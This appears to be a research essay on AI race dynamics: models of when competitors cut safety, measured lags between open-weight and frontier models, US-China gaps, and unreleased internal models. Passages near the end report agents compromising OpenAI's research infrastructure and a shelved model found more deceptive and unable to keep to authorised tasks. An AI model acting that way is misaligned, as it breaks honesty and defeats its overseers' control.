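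The number of competitors may depend on the prize. *The race for an artificial general intelligence* (Naudé and Dimitri, 2019) assumes that every participant must pay for research whether or not it wins. Only the most competitive teams take part in a winner-takes-all race of this kind. A weak company that joins the industry might therefore not enter the race.

### What competitors know about one another

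Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that knowing more about teams' capabilities can increase the risk. With two teams, maximum enmity and μ = 4, the risk is zero when nobody knows any team's capability, 8 per cent when each team knows only its own, and 23 per cent when every team knows everyone's. A leader that can see a close rival has to cut its precautions to stay ahead. At lower enmity, however, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capabilities than only their own, as the table shows for e = 0.5.

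This result depends heavily on the rule that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a race between two states. A parameter m, which they call decisiveness, sets how reliably better performance wins. A state with a lead of 0.3 wins 57 per cent of the time when m = 1 and 95 per cent when m = 10, and as m grows without limit the model approaches the rule that Armstrong and colleagues used. The states compete less when public information shows that they are far apart, but cut safety drastically when it shows that they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect is stronger unless decisiveness is high, so openness usually lowers the risk.

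A close race is not necessarily the most dangerous either. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), two states gradually learn about a risky technology and decide at each stage whether to use it or wait until they understand it better. If they are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard holds back until it catches up. If they are very hostile and the laggard is close enough to have a chance of winning, it gambles on an unsafe version, and the risk falls when it draws level. The result depends on the technology becoming safer over time, so that a state level with its rival has a reason to wait.

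*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) supports the idea that competitors who fall behind become reckless. Participants chose between safe and unsafe development under three levels of risk, and falling behind made them more likely to choose unsafe development. But unsafe choices endangered only the participant who made them, so the experiment did not test whether people would risk a catastrophe that also hurt their rivals.

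The leader in a technology race might ease competition with a laggard by helping it. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) studies a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards for being ahead are high, the pact works only if the gap between the two is neither too wide nor too narrow.

Information helps most when competitors have time to respond to it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or pause at any moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety research. The firms can tacitly agree to pace themselves, advancing no faster than safety research, because each knows that the other will start racing if it breaks the agreement. Hidden internal models weaken this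 threat, since a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices. At intermediate levels of risk, pacing lasts only if the delay between building a model and deploying it is short enough. The teams in *Racing to the precipice* choose only once, so they cannot reward restraint or punish a lack of it.

### When second place is nearly as good as first

Most of these models have a single prize. In *Racing to the precipice*, the two-state models of Emery-Xu and of Stafford and their colleagues, and *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, one competitor wins and the contest ends. Several of them still let the loser's reward vary, as does *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), in which the winner of a safe race gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W. If W is zero, a player gains nothing by beating its rival and so has no reason to accept extra danger.

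In these terms, the claim that there is no race to win means that e or W is close to zero. The similarity of leading models doesn't establish this, because it concerns the gap Δ between competitors. Suppose two teams know that the gap between them is 0.05. In *Racing to the precipice*, the chance of disaster is then 95 per cent if enmity is 1, 50 per cent if enmity is 0.1, and zero if enmity is 0.05 or less. Close competition is therefore extremely dangerous when first place is worth much more than second, and harmless when the two are worth nearly the same. Someone who infers from similar benchmark scores that developers have little reason to cut corners is assuming that first place is worth little more than second.

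In this model, danger can persist even when the winner gains only a tiny advantage. If each team knows only its own capability and μ = 1, the risk with two teams approaches 33 per cent, rather than zero, as enmity approaches zero. The teams' scores are so close together that a team can overtake many possible rivals by cutting safety very slightly. All teams can settle on full safety only when enmity is exactly zero.

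This oddity disappears when luck affects who wins. With the payoffs that Emery-Xu and colleagues use, full safety by both states is an equilibrium whenever enmity multiplied by decisiveness (m) is at most 1, whatever the states know about each other. If m = 10, enmity of 0.1 or less is enough. If m = 1, full safety is possible even between states that find losing as bad as a disaster, because cutting precautions raises a state's chance of winning too little to justify the risk. The incentive to cut corners can therefore disappear either because second place is good or because a small lead seldom decides who comes first.

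Sharing the prize reduces risk by making second place more valuable. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends the model of Armstrong and colleagues to a windfall clause, a promise by AI companies to share extremely large profits. If two teams begin with an enmity of 1 and agree that the winner will give the loser a third of the prize, the loser gets half as much as the winner, which is equivalent to an enmity of 0.5. With public information and μ = 1, this lowers the risk from 67 to 42 per cent, and an equal split would remove it.

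The risk depends on how competitors share the prize as well as on whether they share it. Polborn points out that the chance of winning in his model can also be read as a share of the benefits, which leaves the equations and the risks unchanged. A market divided among several companies can therefore be as dangerous as a race with one winner if small advantages bring much larger shares. With two developers and a prize worth a tenth of the loss from catastrophe, lowering d from 30 to 0.3 reduces the risk from 42 per cent to 0.7 per cent.

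Rewards that arrive repeatedly can still favour speed. In *To regulate or not* (2019), teams share a fixed benefit in every round in proportion to how fast they develop. If one of two equally fast teams becomes 50 per cent faster by skipping precautions, it gets 60 per cent of that round's benefit instead of half. If a team caught doing this loses its whole share, and precautions have no drawback other than slower development, skipping them raises the team's expected benefit as long as the chance of being caught is below one in six.

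Fudenberg and Koh's model has no prize. Each firm earns continuous profits, which grow at a rate α with its own capability and shrink at a rate β with its rival's. Safety research advances at a speed g, where 1 is a firm's maximum speed. If the risk from racing is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain pacing. If it is above (1 − g)α, they can, and constant racing is no longer an equilibrium. Between these thresholds, both patterns are equilibria, and the firms may get stuck in a race although both would earn more by slowing down together. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, this range runs from 0.5 to 1.

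The width of this trap is (1 − g)β, so it nearly disappears when a rival's progress does little harm. But weak rivalry is not enough for safety if development pays well in itself. If β falls from 1 to 0.1, the lower limit rises from 0.5 to 0.95, and at a constant risk of 0.7 firms that could have paced themselves now always race. They race because each earns more from better AI, no longer to beat each other, and neither counts the harm that a disaster would do to anyone else.

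A firm can even do better by releasing its AI second rather than first. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that firms release AI too early when the first to market has an advantage, and that this is more likely when their technologies are similar. Without such an advantage, firms may instead wait to learn from their rivals' experiments, which can leave too few firms willing to go first.

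Gan's model gives some idea of how much the prize might matter. In the main case, a lab that arrives a year before both of its rivals has a 55 per cent chance of winning, compared with one in three if all arrive together. Making the contest half as decisive lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 49 per cent. If arriving early has no effect on who wins, the chance of catastrophe falls to 12 per cent. That is still twice the 6 per cent that the labs would choose under a common rule, because each lab counts only a third of the danger its own speed creates. Gan had no measurement of how decisive the contest is, so he chose the value that would make three labs devote half their computing power to research. The large effect of the prize partly reflects that choice.

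In Gan's model, labs also slow to the pace of the common rule if they all publish their discoveries immediately, since none can then get ahead. This is the strictest version of the claim that no lead lasts, and it requires that discoveries reach rivals without delay. If a lab delays publication or keeps some research private, it gains a head start and some of the race returns.

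## Measured gaps between the models that developers release

Release dates and test scores show how quickly followers catch up with a better model. The lag is the number of days between the date a leader first reached a given score on a test and the date a follower reached it. This number depends heavily on the choice of test.

### How the arithmetic works

AI researcher Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) compares open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers don't release the weights. It uses the Progress Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, because the index puts models from different years on one scale. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, and the model scored 337. The first closed model to score at least that much was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, released 64 days earlier. This gap had grown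 to 93 days by 3 December because nobody had released a better open-weight model.

A lag measured this way grows by a day each day until the follower's next release, when it drops. Release-day figures therefore show the lag at its lowest. A developer that released a new model every four months, each 64 days behind at release, would be about 124 days behind on average.

A new model from the leader doesn't change the lag. By 3 December, Anthropic's newer Fable 5.2 had raised the top closed score to 368, which left Kimi K3.1 Pro 31 points short, but the lag was 93 days with or without Fable 5.2.

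In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) distinguishes a backward-looking gap from a forward-looking one. The backward-looking gap is the time since the leader was where the follower is now. The forward-looking gap is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's current level, which has to be forecast. The backward-looking gap can stay small for months after a leader jumps ahead. Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced on 16 July 2026, scored between two OpenAI models from 5 February and 5 March on one broad index, so its backward-looking gap was 4.4 to 5.3 months. But Anthropic had launched a much stronger model, Mythos Preview, in April without a general release. scaling01 estimated that, if past trends held, Moonshot would match Mythos Preview about 8.6 months after that model's launch, while the trend for Chinese developers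 as a whole implied 11 months.

### The average lag of open-weight models

In October 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put the average lag of the best open-weight models at three months. It found a four-month lag for January to May 2026. Both figures are based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score.

Epoch's method avoids the problem with release-day figures. For every day in the period, Epoch takes the best open-weight model available and finds the most recent date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better. It then averages the lags between the two dates. To test for significance, Epoch recalculates the scores many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. It counts the open-weight model as having caught up if that model scores higher in at least 5 per cent of the resamples.

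This test is generous, and the 2026 lag would be six months if Epoch AI required the open-weight model to score higher outright. That longer lag fits Epoch's other numbers better. The average gap in 2026 was 8 points, which is about seven months of progress at the 14 points a year by which Epoch estimates the frontier has advanced since September 2024.

The increase from three months to four is weak evidence that leaders are pulling away. The gap in points rose only from about 7 to 8, and the 90 per cent confidence interval for the later figure is 7 to 11. Raschka's release-day lags show no steady trend either. They were 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and 95 for Kimi K3 in July 2026. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model on Raschka's measure, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December 2026, so it trailed the Chinese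 leader by about three months.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, think averages of this kind hide a cycle. They divide the history of language models into eras of early scaling, reasoning and agents. In each era, a closed developer pulls ahead with an advance, then others work out what it did and close the gap. They found that open-weight models took half as long to match the first closed model in each new era as in the one before.

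That result is compatible with a nearly constant average lag, because the leaders have released several better models by the time followers match the first model of an era. Followers can copy each breakthrough faster and still be as far behind the newest model as before.

### Public tests and private ones

Anyone can read the questions in a public benchmark, so a developer can train on them by accident or adjust a model until its score goes up. Private benchmarks make both harder. A spring 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks found that open-weight models were about four to six months behind on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months on the eight private ones.

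The comparison measures the time from when a closed model first passes a threshold on a benchmark to when an open-weight model passes the same threshold. Thresholds are usually set at every 5 per cent. For instance, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds in September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 passed them 4.3 months later. The result is based on about 110 such measurements. On both kinds of test, the lag was shortest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and grew afterwards.

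The private figure may be somewhat too high. Testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and these companies sometimes serve slightly degraded versions. Some of the tests are also only partly private, and the most likely leaks would help closed models.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) avoided the hosting problem by running DeepSeek V4 Pro on cloud servers it controlled and reproducing one of DeepSeek's published scores. DeepSeek's own results implied that the model was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. In May 2026, CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked the ones on which the model did badly.

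Most of the difference came from particular tests. On three sets of competition mathematics problems, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96 or 97 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96 to 100. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, DeepSeek scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. On a partly private test of abstract reasoning, DeepSeek scored 46 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 79.

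The statistical model behind CAISI's overall figure helps to explain why easy tests make developers look equal. Each AI model has a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

If two models are one unit of capability apart, the stronger one succeeds 73 per cent of the time on a task that the weaker one manages half the time. On a task four units easier, the weaker model succeeds 98.2 per cent of the time and the stronger one 99.3 per cent. Their scores on the easier task are nearly tied, even though the difference in capability is the same. On CAISI's combined scale, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were more than twelve times DeepSeek V4 Pro's.

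CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the same pattern in another Chinese model. Z.ai said that GLM-5.2's coding ability fell between that of two Claude Opus versions Anthropic had released in the previous two months. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months old. GLM-5.2 came within about two points of the best score on every mathematics test but scored only 42 per cent on PortBench, where GPT-5.5 again scored 78 per cent.

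The claim that followers soon match a better model usually rests on public scores. If the private tests are accurate, the lag is up to twice as long as it appears from those scores, and a leader has up to twice as long to use its advantage. Even private tests may understate the lead of large closed developers on everyday work, because these developers have more business customers and learn more from real use, but nobody has measured this directly.

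### Chinese models and the American frontier

The best open-weight models have mostly been Chinese, so the figures above also give a rough measure of China's lag. Some newer comparisons make it look much smaller. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), in ChinaTechNews, reported Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate that Chinese models scored 6 per cent below American ones in June 2026, compared with 9 per cent in May and an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, put the gap at about 3 per cent in October.

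To convert a percentage gap in test scores into a lag in months, you need to know how fast scores are rising. A 3 per cent gap could mean a few weeks on a test where scores are climbing quickly, or a year on one where they have nearly stopped. The gap also shrinks automatically as leaders approach a test's maximum score.

Kimi K3 shows how far the result depends on the test. The table combines figures from scaling01, Raschka and a joint government evaluation.

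| Test | Kimi K3's position in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| WebDev Arena, which ranks web pages built by models | First |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 1.2 to 1.6 months behind |
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 95 days behind when the weights came out |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 4.4 to 5.3 months behind |
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Behind a model seven months old |
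| ExploitBench, attacks that take full control of the target | 0 of 41, against 20 for the best models |

Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58 per cent of the Intelligence Index, which scaling01 regards as a measure of everyday usefulness rather than general ability. The Epoch index accounts for each benchmark's difficulty and how sharply it separates models of similar ability. A customer choosing a coding assistant might reasonably prefer the Intelligence Index, but the Epoch index is more informative about whether a follower could match a leader at unfamiliar research.

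The best independent evidence on the gap comes from cybersecurity. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and had them attack simulated computer networks. On the short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI had measured lags of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed.

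CAISI's separate tests also found that GLM-5.2's cyber ability matched that of Claude Opus 4.6, a model from four months earlier, which makes the lower figure more credible. AISI treats the longer lag as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. A model may also stall because it cannot sustain a long plan, rather than because it lacks hacking skill. Either weakness would still seriously handicap a follower hoping to match a leader's agents.

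The two institutes' later joint test, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the same 32-step attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the most reliable closed model completed it seven times. One success in ten could be enough for an attacker who can keep trying, so a model well behind the frontier may still be dangerous.

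In August, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a public test of finding known security flaws. GLM-5.3 trailed both models on ExploitBench, which requires models to turn flaws into working attacks. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models on an index of cyber tests. In September, Epoch had found a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about IKEA furniture assembly.

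None of these lags accounts for cost. scaling01 thinks they understate the American lead, because Kimi K3 is very large and reasons less efficiently than American models. But some earlier Chinese models cost less to use than American ones. AISI compared GLM-5.2 with Claude Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks that both solved reliably, and found that at advertised rates GLM-5.2 cost about $6 per task and Opus 4.6 about $15. A developer four months behind can therefore compete for work that its model already does well enough.

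### How often the lead changes among American firms

The leading American companies are closer to one another than most Chinese developers are to any of them. According to Epoch's scores, the lead changed at least six times between September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, and late May 2026.

| Date | New leader | Model | Time in front |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2025 | Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16 days |
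| 16 April 2025 | OpenAI | o3 | 216 days |
| 18 November 2025 | Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 23 days |
| 11 December 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5.2 | 70 days |
| 19 February 2026 | Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 days |
| 5 March 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.4 Pro | At least 84 days |

The true count may be slightly higher, since xAI's Grok 4 scored about the same as o3 in July 2025. Still, the lead changed much less often than in Ramez Naam's count of 14 changes among four companies in a year. OpenAI led for about 370 of the 423 days in the table, and Anthropic never led.

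Both counts depend on tiny differences. When OpenAI retook the lead in December 2025, its best new model scored less than a point above Google's, and each score had a margin of error of several points. The finding that the companies were nearly level is more reliable than any ranking of them. Someone who counts every change on every benchmark will find that the lead changes constantly, partly because noise alone can reorder companies that are this close.

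The gaps between developers have varied. Measured against a trend line through the same index from spring 2024 to February 2026, OpenAI ranged from 1.6 months ahead of the line to 5.7 months behind it, and Google from 0.6 months ahead to 7.2 behind. Anthropic was between 1.2 and 7.1 months behind. xAI fell as much as 11.5 months behind, and Meta 19.5. Meta seemed to have dropped out of the race, but in April 2026 it released Muse Spark, which scored almost the same as Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier. That put Meta within a couple of months of the front.

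Recent scores from Artificial Analysis suggest that fewer companies are now close to the lead. At the start of 2026, OpenAI scored 50 on the Intelligence Index, Anthropic 49 and Google 48, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark*. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) put Anthropic's new Fable 5 nearly five points ahead of any other company's best model. Anthropic's Opus 5 took first place that summer with 61 points, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*.

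OpenAI caught up in early September. Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, reported that GPT-6 Astra clearly beat Fable 5.1 on many measures within days of Fable's release. On the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis scored the two equally at 53. Meta's best model had 48, one point more than the model OpenAI had released in July. (Artificial Analysis had made the index harder by then, and Opus 5's score fell from 61 to 51, so only scores from the same version are comparable.)

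In November, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra second. Anthropic was ahead again by 3 December, when Fable 5.2 led the Progress Index that Raschka used. Anthropic led all of these rankings from June to early December, except for one tie. This doesn't look much like companies overtaking one another with every release.

By late 2026, close competition at the top was mainly between OpenAI and Anthropic. Google had been level with them in January, and Meta was a few months behind in September. Chinese developers were close on public tests of coding and web design, but about half a year behind on broader tests and even further behind on some private ones. At least half a dozen developers were within a year of the frontier, but there may have been only two within a month or two of it on unfamiliar work.

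Even these two models differ from task to task. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) tested models on long professional documents, counting an answer only if it met every criterion. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 33.2 per cent of tasks and Fable 5.1 on 26.2 per cent, although their overall scores were the same. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol is six points below Fable 5.1 on the Intelligence Index but also beat it on this test, with 28.2 per cent.

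## Unreleased models and what public comparisons miss

Public rankings cover only released models. They describe the competition accurately if every company releases its best model as soon as it works, or if all companies wait equally long to release theirs. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both had models well ahead of the ones they sold, and late in the year both published figures on the unreleased models.

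A short formula connects what outsiders see with what companies have. Suppose the leader releases each level of capability *a* months after first reaching it internally, and the follower waits *b* months. Then

internal lag = public lag + *a* − *b*.

If both developers wait three months to release a finished model, the lag between their public releases matches the real lag. If only the leader waits, a follower that looks four months behind is really seven months behind.

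### The charts of November and December 2026

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November by OpenAI's chief scientist, gives the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 and of one unreleased model. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The loss measures how badly it predicts, so lower is better. Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December with Anthropic's losses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Its charts include three unreleased models and also give scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The figures below come from an account by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

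| Anthropic model | Index score | Compared with Fable 5.2 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2, the best released model | 179.4 | – | 0.237 |
| Unreleased, August 2026 | 175.8 | 3.6 points below | 0.238 |
| Unreleased, September 2026 | 181.8 | 2.4 points above | 0.231 |
| Unreleased, November 2026 | 186.3 | 6.9 points above | 0.225 |

The November model is the strongest Anthropic uses internally. Its 6.9-point lead over Fable 5.2 is larger than the 4.7-point gap between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The unreleased models gained 10.5 points between August and November, and at that pace the lead equals about two months of progress. Even the August model was 1.2 points above Fable 5.1.

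OpenAI's unreleased model had a loss of 0.732, against 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, its best released model. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) that OpenAI's losses fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and have fallen by about 0.156 a year since then. The difference of 0.029 between the two models equals a little over two months of progress at the newer rate, compared with about sixteen months at the old one.

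The two companies' unreleased models therefore seem to have been about equally far ahead of their products. If so, *a* and *b* roughly cancel, and public tests are a fair guide to how the two companies compare. Comparisons with Chinese developers are less reliable. Open-weight models lag by four to six months on public benchmarks, but if Chinese developers release their best models immediately, the actual lag is six to nine months. It would be shorter if Moonshot or Z.ai also holds models back.

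### What the charts leave out

These charts don't show which company has the better unreleased model, because Anthropic's loss of 0.225 and OpenAI's loss of 0.732 are on different scales. OpenAI measured its losses on text from its own codebase. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word, which lowers the loss per token.

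The index scores are easier to compare, but Anthropic had no score for OpenAI's unreleased model. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4, three points below Fable 5.2. Some of that difference may come from the testing, because Anthropic ran its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public configuration. Anthropic's best internal model scored 9.9 points above OpenAI's best public one, but 6.9 of those points are its lead over Anthropic's own best public model. Anthropic also used its own index. Todd writes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it probably draws on more internal benchmarks than Epoch's index does, so its scores can't be compared with Epoch's published ones.

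More importantly, loss doesn't capture the effect of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good answers. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 had the same loss of 0.904, and o3 was only slightly lower at 0.902. Yet the three scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's index. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss than any of them, 0.876, but scored only 137. OpenAI's unreleased model may therefore be much more than two months ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra, or not yet usefully ahead at all if it has had little reinforcement learning.

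*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that OpenAI admits it measured the losses on a small amount of data. It also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) summarises OpenAI as saying that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. A further drop of 0.029 could bring another such jump or nothing that customers would notice.

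An overall score can also hide a lead in one kind of work. In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report that covered an unreleased "Model 2". Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* highlights a test of whether AI could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, on which Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent, against 50.3 for Mythos 5 and 54.8 for the older Mythos Preview. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic might have kept the model back because it was specialised for internal tasks, was too dangerous to release, or would speed up competitors. An unreleased model could do most to lengthen its developer's lead through its research ability.

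Both charts are voluntary, and they cover two companies. Mowshowitz called on Google and the other frontier developers to publish theirs.

### Restricted and cancelled releases

Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview off general sale in April 2026 because of its ability to attack computer systems. OpenAI released a similar model, GPT-5.5, within weeks, so Anthropic's restraint only briefly kept this level of hacking ability off the market. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* described GPT-5.5 as only slightly worse than Mythos at carrying out a cyberattack, and the UK's AISI rated GPT-5.5 the most capable model in the world on individual cyber tasks. OpenAI was almost certainly already testing GPT-5.5 when Anthropic announced Mythos, so the two companies' best internal models were close, at least in this field.

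In June Anthropic released Fable 5 with a different kind of restriction. According to the system card, a report on the abilities and risks of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic had made Claude less effective at frontier AI development, such as building pretraining software or designing AI chips. Anthropic said that recent models could accelerate their own development, and that it did not want to speed up the developers most willing to break its rules against using Claude to build competing models. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) drew attention to the passage. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* reported the same limits, along with separate restrictions from the US government.

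Anthropic's researchers presumably work without this limitation. If so, an outsider who tests Fable on AI research will underestimate what Anthropic can do with the same model, and comparing release dates alone will not show the difference.

OpenAI's delays in the summer of 2026 began with a security failure in which agents compromised its research infrastructure. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company shut down a service it used for training on 20 July and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. On 7 August, OpenAI told Axios that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, an upcoming model (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). It moved work on Astra into more secure environments. Seetharaman reported for Reuters on 1 September that Astra was significantly more capable in OpenAI's tests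 than GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's best public model. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra within days of that report.

For at least three weeks, public comparisons ranked OpenAI by a model well below its best. Anthropic led those rankings all summer, and part of that lead reflected OpenAI's caution about releasing Astra. It is hard to say how much, because Anthropic also had a stronger unreleased model in August.

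Unlike a delay in release, a pause in training also holds back the internal frontier. OpenAI kept some of the larger reinforcement learning runs for future versions of Astra on hold until 28 August, but much of the computing power went to other work in the meantime. In the week after the restrictions of 7 August, OpenAI's computing power for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent, but increased use on other models offset about 85 per cent of the drop.

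OpenAI then cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) quoted OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead.

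Judging by its releases, OpenAI seemed to make no progress from early September to November. It had already introduced an alignment evaluation that Astra and similar models must pass before its own staff can use them. A model that fails such a test may add little to its developer's real lead, because an internal model counts towards the internal frontier only if the company can use it.

Daniel Kokotajlo's prediction that leading AI companies would "go quiet" has only partly come true so far. Both companies kept releasing models every few months and published more about their unreleased models than before. But each kept its best model to itself, and Anthropic also limited how much its released model could help competitors.

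### Results that both companies announced together

Some evidence about the internal frontiers comes from mathematics. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that an internal model had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. This 1999 hypothesis held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, must grow exponentially with the number of variables. 新智元's *计算机领域天塌了！两大巨头同日宣布：世纪猜想ETH被证伪* (2026) reported that Anthropic's model found the core algorithm without human intervention, and *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026) dated that discovery to 16 October.

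It happened again four weeks later, on 23 November, when Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounted in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). This algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP had been open since the late 1970s.

*Модели OpenAI и Anthropic одновременно опровергли гипотезу экспоненциального времени* (Самойлова, 2026) described the October results from OpenAI and Anthropic as independent. The simplest explanation for the matching results is that the two companies' models had become about equally good at mathematics and reached the same problems at about the same time.

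News of one result may instead have prompted the other. Most computer scientists believed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so a rumour that it was false would have given a rival good reason to stop looking for a proof and search for a fast algorithm. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that three academics whom OpenAI recruited to review its work signed no confidentiality agreement. If OpenAI approached them before 26 October, they were free to talk about the work, and such a rumour could have spread.

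This explanation weakens the evidence that the developers are close, but does not remove it. The rival would still have needed a model that could complete the work within days or weeks of hearing the rumour. A public announcement is a harder way to explain the November case, because a few hours is very little time to find, write up and formally check a proof. OpenAI probably had most of its proof before Anthropic published.

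The discoveries may also have been further apart than the announcements. A company with a finished proof might wait while reviewers check it, then publish at once on learning that a competitor is about to. Anthropic had its core algorithm ten days before it announced the result, and OpenAI could have had its own for a longer or shorter time. Still, a company that wants the credit has little reason to keep a famous result secret for months, so the lag on these two problems was probably a matter of weeks.

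Even a true tie on two problems would show only that both models were capable enough to solve them. One might have needed far more computing power, or might be able to solve many problems that the other cannot. Matching results also attract more attention than results that one company reaches alone. A fair test would give both models the same list of open problems and the same amount of computing power, and count every problem each one solves.

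### What outsiders could measure

Companies' internal progress would be easier to compare if we knew when each model finished training, when the company's staff began using it, and when customers got it. If the time from training to release lengthens at the leading company but not at its rivals, the lag between their internal models is growing even when public scores stay level. Some of these dates are already available. OpenAI's account shows that Astra was far enough along for cyber evaluations by 7 August, about a month before its release.

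Comparisons of unreleased models need a measure of capability as well as the dates when training finished, because a newly trained model may be no better than the one the company already sells. Kaplan's index charts come closest to providing such a measure, and they would be more useful if they included other companies' unreleased models on the same scale.

Companies could also report how much they use unreleased models. OpenAI's figures on how it divided computing power between Astra-class and other models show that a company can do this without explaining how a model works. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee a company's AI agents, and how the company allocates computing power. None of these directly measures the gap between internal and released models,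 but a sudden rise in AI's share of the research might be an early sign that a company has a much better model internally. Public benchmarks can't supply this information, as Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges.

Anyone relying on company reports must trust the company's choice of tests and dates. Embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to employees', can check those reports. METR studied Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October 2026, and interviewed its staff. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

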